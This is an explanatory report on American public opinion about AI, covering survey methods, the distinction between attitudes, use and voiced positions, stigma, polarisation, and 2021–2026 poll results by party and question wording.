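# Public opinion on AI and the social cost of speaking for or against it

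## Attitudes, use and voiced positions: the ideas needed to read the evidence

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) covers what people think of AI systems such as chatbots and image generators, of the companies that build them, and of their effects on work and society. In the United States it leans negative. In June 2026, 52% of adults told the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, that they were more concerned than excited about AI, while 9% were more excited than concerned. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports the same lean in four other polls. Separate research in psychology, sociology and political science examines how colleagues, clients and friends treat a person who uses AI, refuses it or takes a side on it. Readers easily confuse the two kinds of evidence.

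An illustrator at an advertising agency might think that generative AI, the software that produces images or text on request, is bad for her profession, but still make drafts with an image generator because her manager wants them sooner. She might tell nobody outside the agency and never have written about AI online. A pollster who reached her would count her as an opponent of AI, the maker of the image generator would count her as a customer, and a researcher who searched social media for illustrators' views would not find her.

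She is invented, but the data include people in her position. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professional artists, of whom 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. So at least 14% disliked it and used it anyway. Artists who had used it were often under pressure to do so from an employer or a client.

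Three terms help distinguish such cases. An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of AI, which researchers mostly learn by asking. AI use means working with AI tools, whether or not the person approves of them or tells anyone. A voiced position is a view for or against AI that a person expresses to others, by speaking, signing a pledge, putting a "no AI" label on a shop page or refusing in front of colleagues to use AI. Someone who says "I drafted this with a chatbot" reveals that they use AI but doesn't voice a position, although listeners may well infer one.

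A person's attitude toward AI, their use of it and the position they voice are poor guides to one another. Quinnipiac University's poll of March 2026, one of the five that Roser compares, found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. Speaking out is a separate choice. In Creative Boom's *Should you be publicly anti-AI?*, an anonymous freelancer asked the design magazine's readers for advice. The designer Max Hofert answered that his studio was loudly opposed to generative AI and that business was booming. Nvard Yerkanian, also a designer, advised showing the value of human work instead of campaigning against AI-generated work. Two designers with the same attitude and the same tools could follow these opposite pieces of advice. So an experiment in which people think less of an AI user doesn't show how they would treat someone who praises AI but never uses it, or someone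 who lectures colleagues on why nobody should use it.

### What people argue about

People disagree about AI on several separate issues. Many employers who cut staff now cite AI as the reason, and critics see a threat to livelihoods, while supporters expect faster growth and shorter working weeks. Artists and writers object that companies trained models on their work without consent. Defenders reply that a model learns from published work much as a person does. Supporters of AI in creative work say it removes drudgery and lets more people make things, while critics point to lost commissions and large amounts of low-quality imitation. People who live near data centres complain about strained power grids, water use and gas turbines, and the industry points to more efficient hardware and AI's help with climate research. Some prominent researchers warn that advanced systems could escape human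 control, but others think the danger is remote or manageable. Supporters also expect cures for diseases and faster scientific discovery. Critics doubt that these benefits will arrive or, if they do, that they will reach ordinary people.

People who agree in one of these disputes may disagree in another. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) severely criticise the AI industry but regard talk of human extinction as free advertising for the companies. They also argue that "AI" has no single meaning and can refer to a statistical method, a chatbot, a data centre or a superintelligence that nobody has built. Their conclusion that public alarm therefore serves corporate interests is contestable, but the ambiguity of the word matters regardless, because two respondents who tick "AI does more harm than good" may have different things in mind. Meredith Blumenfeld,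 a graphic designer who wrote to Creative Boom, welcomes AI for reformatting spreadsheets and rejects it for brainstorming, and a single for-or-against question would record only one of these views.

### Stigma depends on the group

A stigma is a mark that lowers a person's standing in the eyes of a particular group, so the same trait can be a stigma in one group and not in another. In his 1963 book *Stigma*, the sociologist Erving Goffman called for "a language of relationships, not attributes". He observed that people without a college degree hid the lack of one in some American jobs, while the few graduates in other jobs hid their degrees. He also quoted a professional criminal who used to look over his shoulder before entering a public library, in case anyone he knew was watching, though a middle-class boy would have gone in without hesitation.

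AI use works in much the same way among the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed. One illustrator wrote that art directors blacklist anyone they catch with AI art. A marketing worker recalled a boss saying that employees had to embrace AI if they wanted a future in the company. Another illustrator had publishing clients who strictly enforced a ban on AI and advertising clients who minded it less.

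Goffman also separated the discredited, whose mark others already know about, from the discreditable, whose mark is still hidden. The illustrator at the agency is discreditable among her fellow illustrators, and her problem is to control who finds out. Someone who has publicly praised AI art can no longer do that. Suspicion can also do damage when an artist has not used AI. One artist in the Jiang survey feared a false accusation and now records the making of most pieces as proof. The sociologists Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, prefer the word "label" to "attribute" because other people attach a label and may be wrong.

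Link and Phelan use the term "stigma" only when people label a difference, tie it to a stereotype, separate "them" from "us", take away status or opportunities, and have enough power to make these actions effective. An art director who can withhold commissions has that power, but a stranger who posts an insult under a picture usually does not. Much of the hostility that AI users and AI critics report may therefore fall short of stigma. To show stigma, a researcher would need evidence of lost work, lost friends or lost standing.

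### Three senses of polarisation

Commentators who call AI "polarising" may mean that people's views of it are widely spread, that those views line up with party membership (partisan sorting), or that people dislike and distrust those on the other side (affective polarisation). Political scientists usually measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The score is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other.

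Two invented towns show how much these can differ. Each has 1,000 residents, half in party A and half in party B, and everyone rates AI from 0 (very bad for society) to 10 (very good).

| | Ashby | Brook |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of AI | 500 people at 4, 500 at 6 | 500 people at 0, 500 at 10 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 1 | 5 |
| Ratings by party | All of party A at 4, all of party B at 6 | Each party split evenly between 0 and 10 |
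| Correlation of party with rating | 1 | 0 |
| Warmth to own party minus warmth to the other | 75 − 20 = 55 | 75 − 60 = 15 |

Ashby's residents nearly agree about AI, yet party predicts opinion perfectly and the parties detest each other. Brook's residents disagree almost as much as they could, but the disagreement is within each party, and members of different parties get along. A newspaper that reported only the gap between party averages, which is 2 points in Ashby and 0 in Brook, would miss the deeper disagreement in Brook.

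The United States has become somewhat more like Ashby. Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, used American election surveys from 1972 to 2004 to argue that sorting raises anger and bias more than it changes people's positions on issues. She reasons that when party and ideology line up, the two identities reinforce each other, and a threat to the party feels like a threat to oneself. The result is a country that "agrees on many things but is bitterly divided nonetheless". Lelkes (2016), in *Mass Polarization*, likewise found that the public as a whole had not moved to the extremes, although Democrats and Republicans followed their party's line more consistently than before. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, report that the thermometer gap widened from about 23 degrees in 1978 to 41 in 2016, mainly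 because people rated the other party more coldly.

Pollsters had long asked Americans whether they would mind a child marrying someone from the other party, and read the rising objections as partisan hatred. Klar and colleagues, whose 2018 work is discussed in the review by Iyengar and colleagues, told some respondents that the future in-law seldom talked about politics, and objections fell sharply. When the in-law shared the respondent's party but talked about politics often, objections rose. This finding bears directly on voiced positions because part of what people dislike seems to be having to hear about politics.

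Patterns of opinion found in the United States may not hold in other countries. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) measured polarisation across 155 countries, purely as the spread of opinion. The correlation between people's views on social and economic questions is 0.54 in the United States and 0.01 in the median country. Opinions on a new subject such as AI can join an existing set of partisan views in the United States, but such sets are much weaker elsewhere.

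### Who answers the questions

In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. For American panels, they often draw home addresses from the postal service's file and invite those households by mail. An opt-in panel takes whoever signs up, typically through advertisements or websites that pay for completed surveys.

Random selection lets a pollster calculate sampling error, the error that comes from chance in who is selected. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95 in 100 such samples give a share within that margin of the true figure. With 1,000 respondents and a share of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many people. The difference between two groups has a larger margin than either group's figure. If each group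 has a margin of 3 points, the difference has a margin of about 4. The margin doesn't account for badly worded questions or for people who don't respond. It also doesn't apply to opt-in polls of any size, since AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), guidance from the American pollsters' professional association, restricts it to probability-based surveys.

The way a survey recruits its sample affects its accuracy. In 2021 Pew put the same questions to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, almost 30,000 adults in all, and checked the answers against 28 official statistics. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error reached 11 points. But all three probability panels overstated voter turnout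 by 8 or 9 points, which suggests that politically engaged people are more likely to join them. Such people may also have firmer views on AI.

Much of the error in opt-in surveys comes from respondents who click through for the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports an opt-in survey of 11,114 people in which 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station and 7% said yes to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions. Screening with trap questions like the one about the space station cut the 7% to 1%. Screening by matching respondents to voter records raised it to 12%, because that method excluded honest people who would not give their address. The error is worst for rare experiences. If 7% of a sample say yes to nearly everything, close to 7% will say they have lost a friend over AI even if nobody has.

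Surveys of artists have a related problem, because there is no list of all artists to sample from. Jiang and colleagues recruited largely through the first author's social network and online communities, and they concede that advertising the study as being about workplace effects may have attracted the unhappiest artists. *How Creatives Are Thinking About AI* (2026), by Adobe, which sells AI tools to designers, placed 41% of the creative workers it studied in a "pragmatic middle", most of whom used AI at least weekly. A figure of 99% dislike and one like Adobe's can both be accurate for the people who answered, but neither is a reliable estimate for artists in general.

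### What each kind of study can show

In a vignette experiment, participants read a short description of a person and rate that person, and the researchers vary one detail at random. In a 1987 study that Link and Phelan describe, half the descriptions were of a "former mental patient" and half of a "former back-pain patient". Participants who believed that mental patients in general are dangerous rejected the person labelled a former mental patient, but that belief made no difference when the label was "former back-pain patient". Because the labels were assigned at random, the label must have caused the difference. This reasoning holds even for volunteers from an opt-in panel, although the size of the effect may not carry over to the whole population. Researchers use the same design to measure the social evaluation penalty, the drop in ratings of competence, effort or character that a person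 receives for using AI. *Social Judgments of Generative AI Users* reviews such judgements. Rating a stranger in a written description is still quite different from dealing with a colleague.

Incentivised experiments narrow that distance by attaching money to people's choices. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much to give another. Iyengar and colleagues report that players give more to members of their own party and less to opponents. These choices are harder to dismiss as idle talk than ratings on a scale, though the sums are small and the players will never meet again.

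Interviews and long written answers can show people's reasons. One artist in the Jiang survey had tried the image generator Midjourney and stopped on learning that its makers had used artists' work without permission. A rating scale would not have recorded that sequence of events. The small study *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) recorded queer artists' attitudes toward AI separately from their use of it, and so found participants who strongly disliked generative AI but still used it, if rarely. The study does not present these artists as representative of all queer artists. Studies this small can show that a combination of attitude and use exists and how people explain it, but not how common it is.

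Platform measurements are counts of what people do on a website, such as posts, votes, bans and deletions. The behaviour is unprompted, and researchers can follow it over years. They can measure how often a forum's moderators remove AI images, or whether posts that defend AI lose votes. But the counts leave out members who saw what happened to such posts and decided not to write one.

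## What representative surveys find about opinion on AI

The five polls that Roser compares are all American probability surveys from 2026. Quinnipiac University's interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The other four pollsters used randomly recruited panels. They were Pew Research Center (2026); Gallup, which worked with Bentley University on the survey behind *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026); the Annenberg Public Policy Center, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and Ipsos, whose results ABC News published in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

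All five surveys asked people to weigh the good in AI against the bad, but each worded the question differently. The figures below are percentages, and the remaining respondents were unsure or gave no answer.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Question | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both | 52 | 37 | 9 |
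| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | What "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S." will be over the next 10 years | 39 | 35 | 18 |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm than good, or more good than harm, in people's day-to-day lives | 55 | none offered | 34 |
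| Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57 | none offered | 42 |

The negative answer leads in every poll, by 15 points in the Ipsos poll and 43 in Pew's. Random samples of the same public should not differ that much within a few months, so most of the gap must come from differences in the questions.

### With and without a middle answer

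Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while Ipsos made them choose. A nurse who finds a chatbot useful for writing letters but expects her brother to lose his job to it could tell Pew that she feels both equally, but Ipsos would count her as thinking AI is either good or bad. Pew's 9% is therefore a fair count of people who are mainly enthusiastic, and Ipsos's 42% is a fair count of people who say AI is good when they have to choose.

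Comparing the Gallup and Ipsos polls suggests that people with mixed views on AI would call it good rather than bad by nearly two to one. Nearly everyone who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good would presumably also call it bad. To get from Gallup's 39% negative and 9% positive to Ipsos's 57% "bad" and 42% "good", about 18 points of Gallup's middle group would have to answer "bad" and 33 would have to answer "good". This estimate is crude and the polls were five months apart, but only a large shift in AI's favour between May and October would overturn the conclusion.

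Pew's question also differs from the others because it is about feelings. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI and still think it is good on balance. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately and found that 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both.

Roser's claim that the lean is negative "no matter how you ask" holds for these five polls, but other pollsters have found nearly even splits. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters in December 2025 whether AI "programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, and 41% said good and 40% bad. In Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 35% agreed with the statement that the benefits outweigh the risks, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. Naming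 a familiar product may make respondents think of a helpful tool, while "AI" makes them think of an industry. In Verasight's poll, any respondents who tend to agree with whatever statement they are given would have raised the share favorable to AI. These results don't cast doubt on the negative lean, but they are reasons to distrust any single estimate of its size.

### How strongly people feel

In the Ipsos poll, 17% of adults called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". The remaining answers split evenly, with about 40% on each side, so the 15-point lead for "bad" comes entirely from the "extremely" responses.

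In the Annenberg poll, 21% expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country and 8% a very positive one. The milder answers were less evenly split there and also leaned negative, 18% to 10%. Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned and 6% very excited. In all three polls, Americans with strong opinions of AI were much more likely to be against it than for it. But most Americans don't have a strong opinion. In the Ipsos poll, four in five gave one of the milder answers.

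### For society and for oneself

People are more positive about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February. In it, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one, compared with 31% and 23% for its effect on them personally. Among Ipsos's respondents, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, while 49% called it bad for them personally and 50% called it good. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 50% of voters thought AI was a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% thought it was good for society.

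Quinnipiac's result doesn't fit this pattern. The pollster asked about people's day-to-day lives and got answers about as negative as those Ipsos got about society. Perhaps people think of more harms when an interviewer says the word "harm".

The gap between what people expect for the country and what they fear for themselves is widest on jobs. Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 5% expect more. Gallup found that 79% expect fewer over ten years. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar level of concern about technology in general, at 27% of workers in a Gallup survey. Annenberg asked about losing one's job *or having one's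 hours cut*, and 29% of adults were worried. Another 30% were not working, so about 41% of workers were worried. The mention of shorter hours may explain the higher figure.

Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. This may be wishful thinking, but both predictions could also be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine in ten workers who expected to keep theirs.

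### Too fast, and possibly fatal

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults in late September 2026 about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. In February, Pew surveyed a different panel and found that 63% said "too quickly", 2% said "too slowly", and 16% were not sure. Quinnipiac asked whether AI was moving faster than people had expected, and 51% said it was, but this doesn't show how many objected to the pace.

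Answers about human survival depend heavily on how much certainty the question requires. In a separate Quinnipiac poll in September, which Roser cites, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser fairly concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk, but they may think it is small. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned. When Ipsos asked whether the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, 33% said yes. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

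Even Ipsos's finding that 33% of Americans see a high risk of AI wiping out humanity is hard to interpret, because "high risk" can mean a large chance or a modest chance of something terrible. Respondents did rate extinction well below other dangers: 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without it. But only 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, about the same share as saw a high risk of extinction.

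### Pew's question from 2021 to 2026

Pew has asked about concern and excitement in every year since 2021, longer than the other pollsters have asked theirs.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
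| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that these learn to do things humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Since 2022 it has asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)" without a definition. This slight change in wording can't explain the 14-point jump, which came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the question stayed the same. At most, it could have hidden a real change in opinion between the first two surveys, if people had warmed to AI in 2022 and the new wording offset that in their answers.

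OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks before Pew's December survey, so most respondents would have had little time to hear of it. By the following August, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and prominent researchers had signed public warnings about AI. Any of these events may have changed people's minds, but a pollster who asks once a year can't tell which.

Pew's total has hardly changed since 2023. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so differences among 50%, 51% and 52% could easily be due to chance. However, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes a continued rise among adults under 30. Other pollsters have found bigger changes. Gallup found 40% saying AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting more harm than good rose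 from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, partly because fewer people had no opinion. Among voters polled by Napolitan, "good" led "bad" by 20 points in July 2025 and by one point that December.

These results can be partly reconciled. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2025, but thought AI's harm and good were about equal, could come to think it does more harm and still give Pew the same answer. In Pew's own surveys, the share of people expecting fewer jobs also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, while general concern stayed flat. The most likely explanation is that worry spread in 2023 and that in the past year or so more of the people who were worried have concluded that AI is doing harm. This doesn't explain why Gallup's figure fell before it rose.

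Individuals can also change their answers a lot while the totals stay flat. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in early 2026 and again in the summer. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change well within sampling error. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Many people evidently lean one way on AI without having a fixed answer.

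### Why use has grown and worry has not faded

Over the same years, far more Americans took up chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues report that 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, 23% in 2024 and 34% in 2025, and that 44% were using it in 2026. Use of any chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Pew changed its wording in 2026, so the latest increase in both series is less certain than the near doubling in ChatGPT use from 2023 to 2025, when the wording stayed the same.

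Together with the table above, these figures show that use and worry did not always rise together. In Pew's surveys, worry jumped before most people had tried a chatbot, then held steady as use spread. In Quinnipiac's, both rose between 2025 and 2026. The share who had used AI to research something they were curious about went from 37% to 51%, and the share expecting more harm than good went from 44% to 55%. Neither pollster found the drop in worry that one might expect as AI became an ordinary part of life. Use can also fall. Annenberg found 22% using AI almost every day in February and March but 16% in June and July, perhaps because schools and universities had closed for the summer.

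The people who use AI and the people who worry about it are partly different groups, but the overlap is large. Annenberg's heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, split evenly on its impact, with 29% expecting a positive effect and 29% a negative one. Light users were negative by 40% to 14%, and non-users by 54% to 9%. This doesn't prove that using AI improves people's opinion of it, since people who already like it will use it more. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 27% of adults said they had never used AI tools and 80% were concerned about AI, so even if every non-user was concerned, about half of all adults must have been both users and concerned.

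Worry about AI doesn't seem to come from ignorance either. Gallup found that 70% of adults considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024, and their opinions of it got worse over the past year. People who say they know more about AI seem to feel more strongly about it, both positively and negatively. In Quinnipiac's poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything, and 12% were very excited, compared with 3%.

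There is little sign that people have tried AI and been disappointed. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said that they hurt it, while most of the rest didn't use them. More people also thought chatbots helped than hurt how well informed they were (28% to 5%) and their creativity (21% to 11%). Only 21% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, but that figure was much the same a year earlier, so it can't explain the change in opinion since.

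Some people use AI because their employer insists, as did many of the artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues. Pew found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work tasks. But compulsion cannot explain much of the recent growth in use. In Quinnipiac's polls, use for school or work projects rose only from 24% to 27%, while use to satisfy curiosity rose by 14 points.

The figures are easier to understand if people use AI because it helps them personally but worry about its effect on society. A commuter can drive to work every day and still wish there were less traffic, knowing that staying at home would not clear the road. Similarly, people can't prevent much of what they fear from AI by not using it themselves. Giving up chatbots, for example, won't save anyone else's job. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas, and medical research was the only one where more people expected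 a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%). The balance was worst for privacy and data security, where 69% expected harm and 6% improvement, followed by children's safety online and employment.

Improvements in AI may also increase both use and worry. Gallup found that since 2023 fewer Americans say AI is worse than people at driving a car (down seven points), giving financial advice (down six) or giving medical advice (down five). A program that gives decent financial advice, for example, is more useful to people who want advice but also more alarming to financial advisers. This is no more than a plausible explanation, because these polls mostly compare different people at one moment. Testing it would require following the same people from before they started using AI until some time afterwards.

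### Concern without opposition

None of the five questions in Roser's comparison was about whether anyone should build or use AI, so the answers shouldn't be read as opinions on that. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans were also about equally likely to want the government to promote technological innovation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 63% of heavy users, who have the most to lose from badly designed rules.

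Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. In that case, 81% would want to rely on both, 14% on the human alone, and 3% on the AI alone. Those who chose both were wary enough of AI to want a less accurate human to check it, but they still wanted it used.

Pollsters find outright opposition when they ask about data centres. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area, and 48% strongly oppose it (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In Annenberg's surveys, opposition rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while the same panel's expectations of AI's effect on the country did not measurably change.

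Opposition to data centres must therefore involve more than a dislike of AI. Annenberg also found that heavy users of AI were far less likely than non-users to expect it to harm the country, yet 60% of them opposed a data centre in their area, against 64% of non-users. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons for their view, 72% picked electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. People could raise all three objections to a large factory. These questions don't measure moral opposition to AI.

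### How much AI matters to voters

Worry about AI is common, but few voters put it near the top of their concerns. In Jain's poll, 6% of registered voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Before the November 2026 congressional elections, Gallup found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). The economy also came first for Pew's respondents (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). On election day, about four in ten voters told the Associated Press that the economy was the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News 2026, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues*).

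Jain reports that 25% of voters think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct but don't count it among their top two issues. One possible explanation is the headline's, that these voters "don't care". Some may not have thought much about extinction until a pollster raised it, and may have given an answer they wouldn't act on. Others may expect extinction to be a century away, or doubt that anyone they could vote for would prevent it. In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In an AP-NORC survey, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have little reason to rank it highly when choosing between them.

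A question about top issues also divides worries into categories that people may not use themselves. Seven or eight in ten adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and some of them will say "the economy" when a pollster asks what matters most in an election.

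## How opinion divides by party, age, country and expertise

Pew's overall figure has hardly changed since 2023, but Democrats have grown more worried and Republicans less. Republicans were the more worried party by about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found the parties level in June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In Pew's June 2026 survey, the shares were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

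Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans, while the national total was 52% in both years. The new 7-point Democratic lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Each party makes up roughly half of Pew's sample, so the margin of error is about 2.5 points for either party and 3.6 points for the difference between them, about half the size of the lead. The one-point difference in 2025 was within that margin.

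### A gap of 7 points or of 24

The gap between the parties depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll for *The Economist* in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so these percentages are less reliable than those from a random sample. The gap is credible, though, because AP-NORC found one almost as wide a few days later using a probability panel. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

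Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) shows that Pew's own respondents also split more sharply on some questions than on the question about concern and excitement. In the table, the June figures come from Pew and the September figures from AP-NORC and YouGov.

| Answer | Month in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June | 56% | 49% | 7 |
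| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries | June | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| Extremely or very important that the US leads in AI | June | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| AI is developing too quickly | September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Timing may explain part of the difference. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes how warnings about disastrous AI capabilities dominated the news in early September, and how President Trump attacked the "doomers" online. AP-NORC and YouGov interviewed people over the next two weeks. But the three June questions went to the same people in the same week, and the gaps still ranged from 7 to 20 points, so the subject of the question matters too. Pew's question about concern and excitement covers many different worries. A Republican who thinks chatbots make schoolchildren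 lazy and a Democrat who fears mass unemployment can both say they are more concerned than excited.

Even the widest of these gaps leaves a lot of disagreement within each party. If the parties are equal in size and independents are excluded, the correlation between party and answer is about 0.07 on Pew's question about concern and 0.24 on YouGov's question about risk. In the invented town of Ashby, where party predicted opinion perfectly, the correlation was 1. A correlation of 0.24 means party accounts for about 6% of the variation in answers.

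### Trust in government, companies and parties

Trust in the government's handling of AI changed faster than concern about AI did. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024, under President Joe Biden, and February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

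Many Americans who were asked whether they trusted their country to regulate AI were presumably thinking about who was president. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States. Pew Research Center also found that in many of the 25 countries it surveyed in 2025, people's trust in their own country to regulate AI was related to their party or their support for the governing coalition.

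Opinion of AI companies has divided by party since 2024. That year, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans held that view. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar change in the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations, where OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

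Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had a party gap of only one point in 2026. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The contrast with OpenAI suggests that people judge an AI company partly by its relationship with the president. But Anthropic is only one company, and Harris had not ranked it before, so nobody knows what its gap would have been without the quarrel. The newspaper exaggerated in saying that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, since 35% of Democrats in the same poll said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, against 44% of Republicans.

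Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. A *New York Times*/Siena poll in September, which Rothschild reports, found that 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. AI was still the Republicans' best issue in the poll, and they trailed by 7 points on both the economy and immigration. When AP-NORC let people answer that they trusted neither party, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% chose the Republicans, so many of the voters who picked a party in the *Times* poll probably did so without enthusiasm.

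### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

One explanation for the reversal is that people take cues from their leaders. Few voters have studied AI policy, so the position of a politician they like is a convenient guide. Trump has said that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to think American leadership in AI is very important. The timing of the fall in Republican concern also roughly fits, since nine points of the ten-point drop had happened by June 2025, five months after Trump returned to office.

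Cues from party leaders explain less about Democrats. Their concern rose from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, under a president of their own party, and Republican concern rose too. Rothschild describes Democratic politicians in 2026 as "all over the map" on AI, so their voters had no single party position to follow. Democrats may instead have reacted against Trump's enthusiasm. Republicans have not followed Trump very closely either. More than half of them think AI is developing too quickly, while he wants to speed it up.

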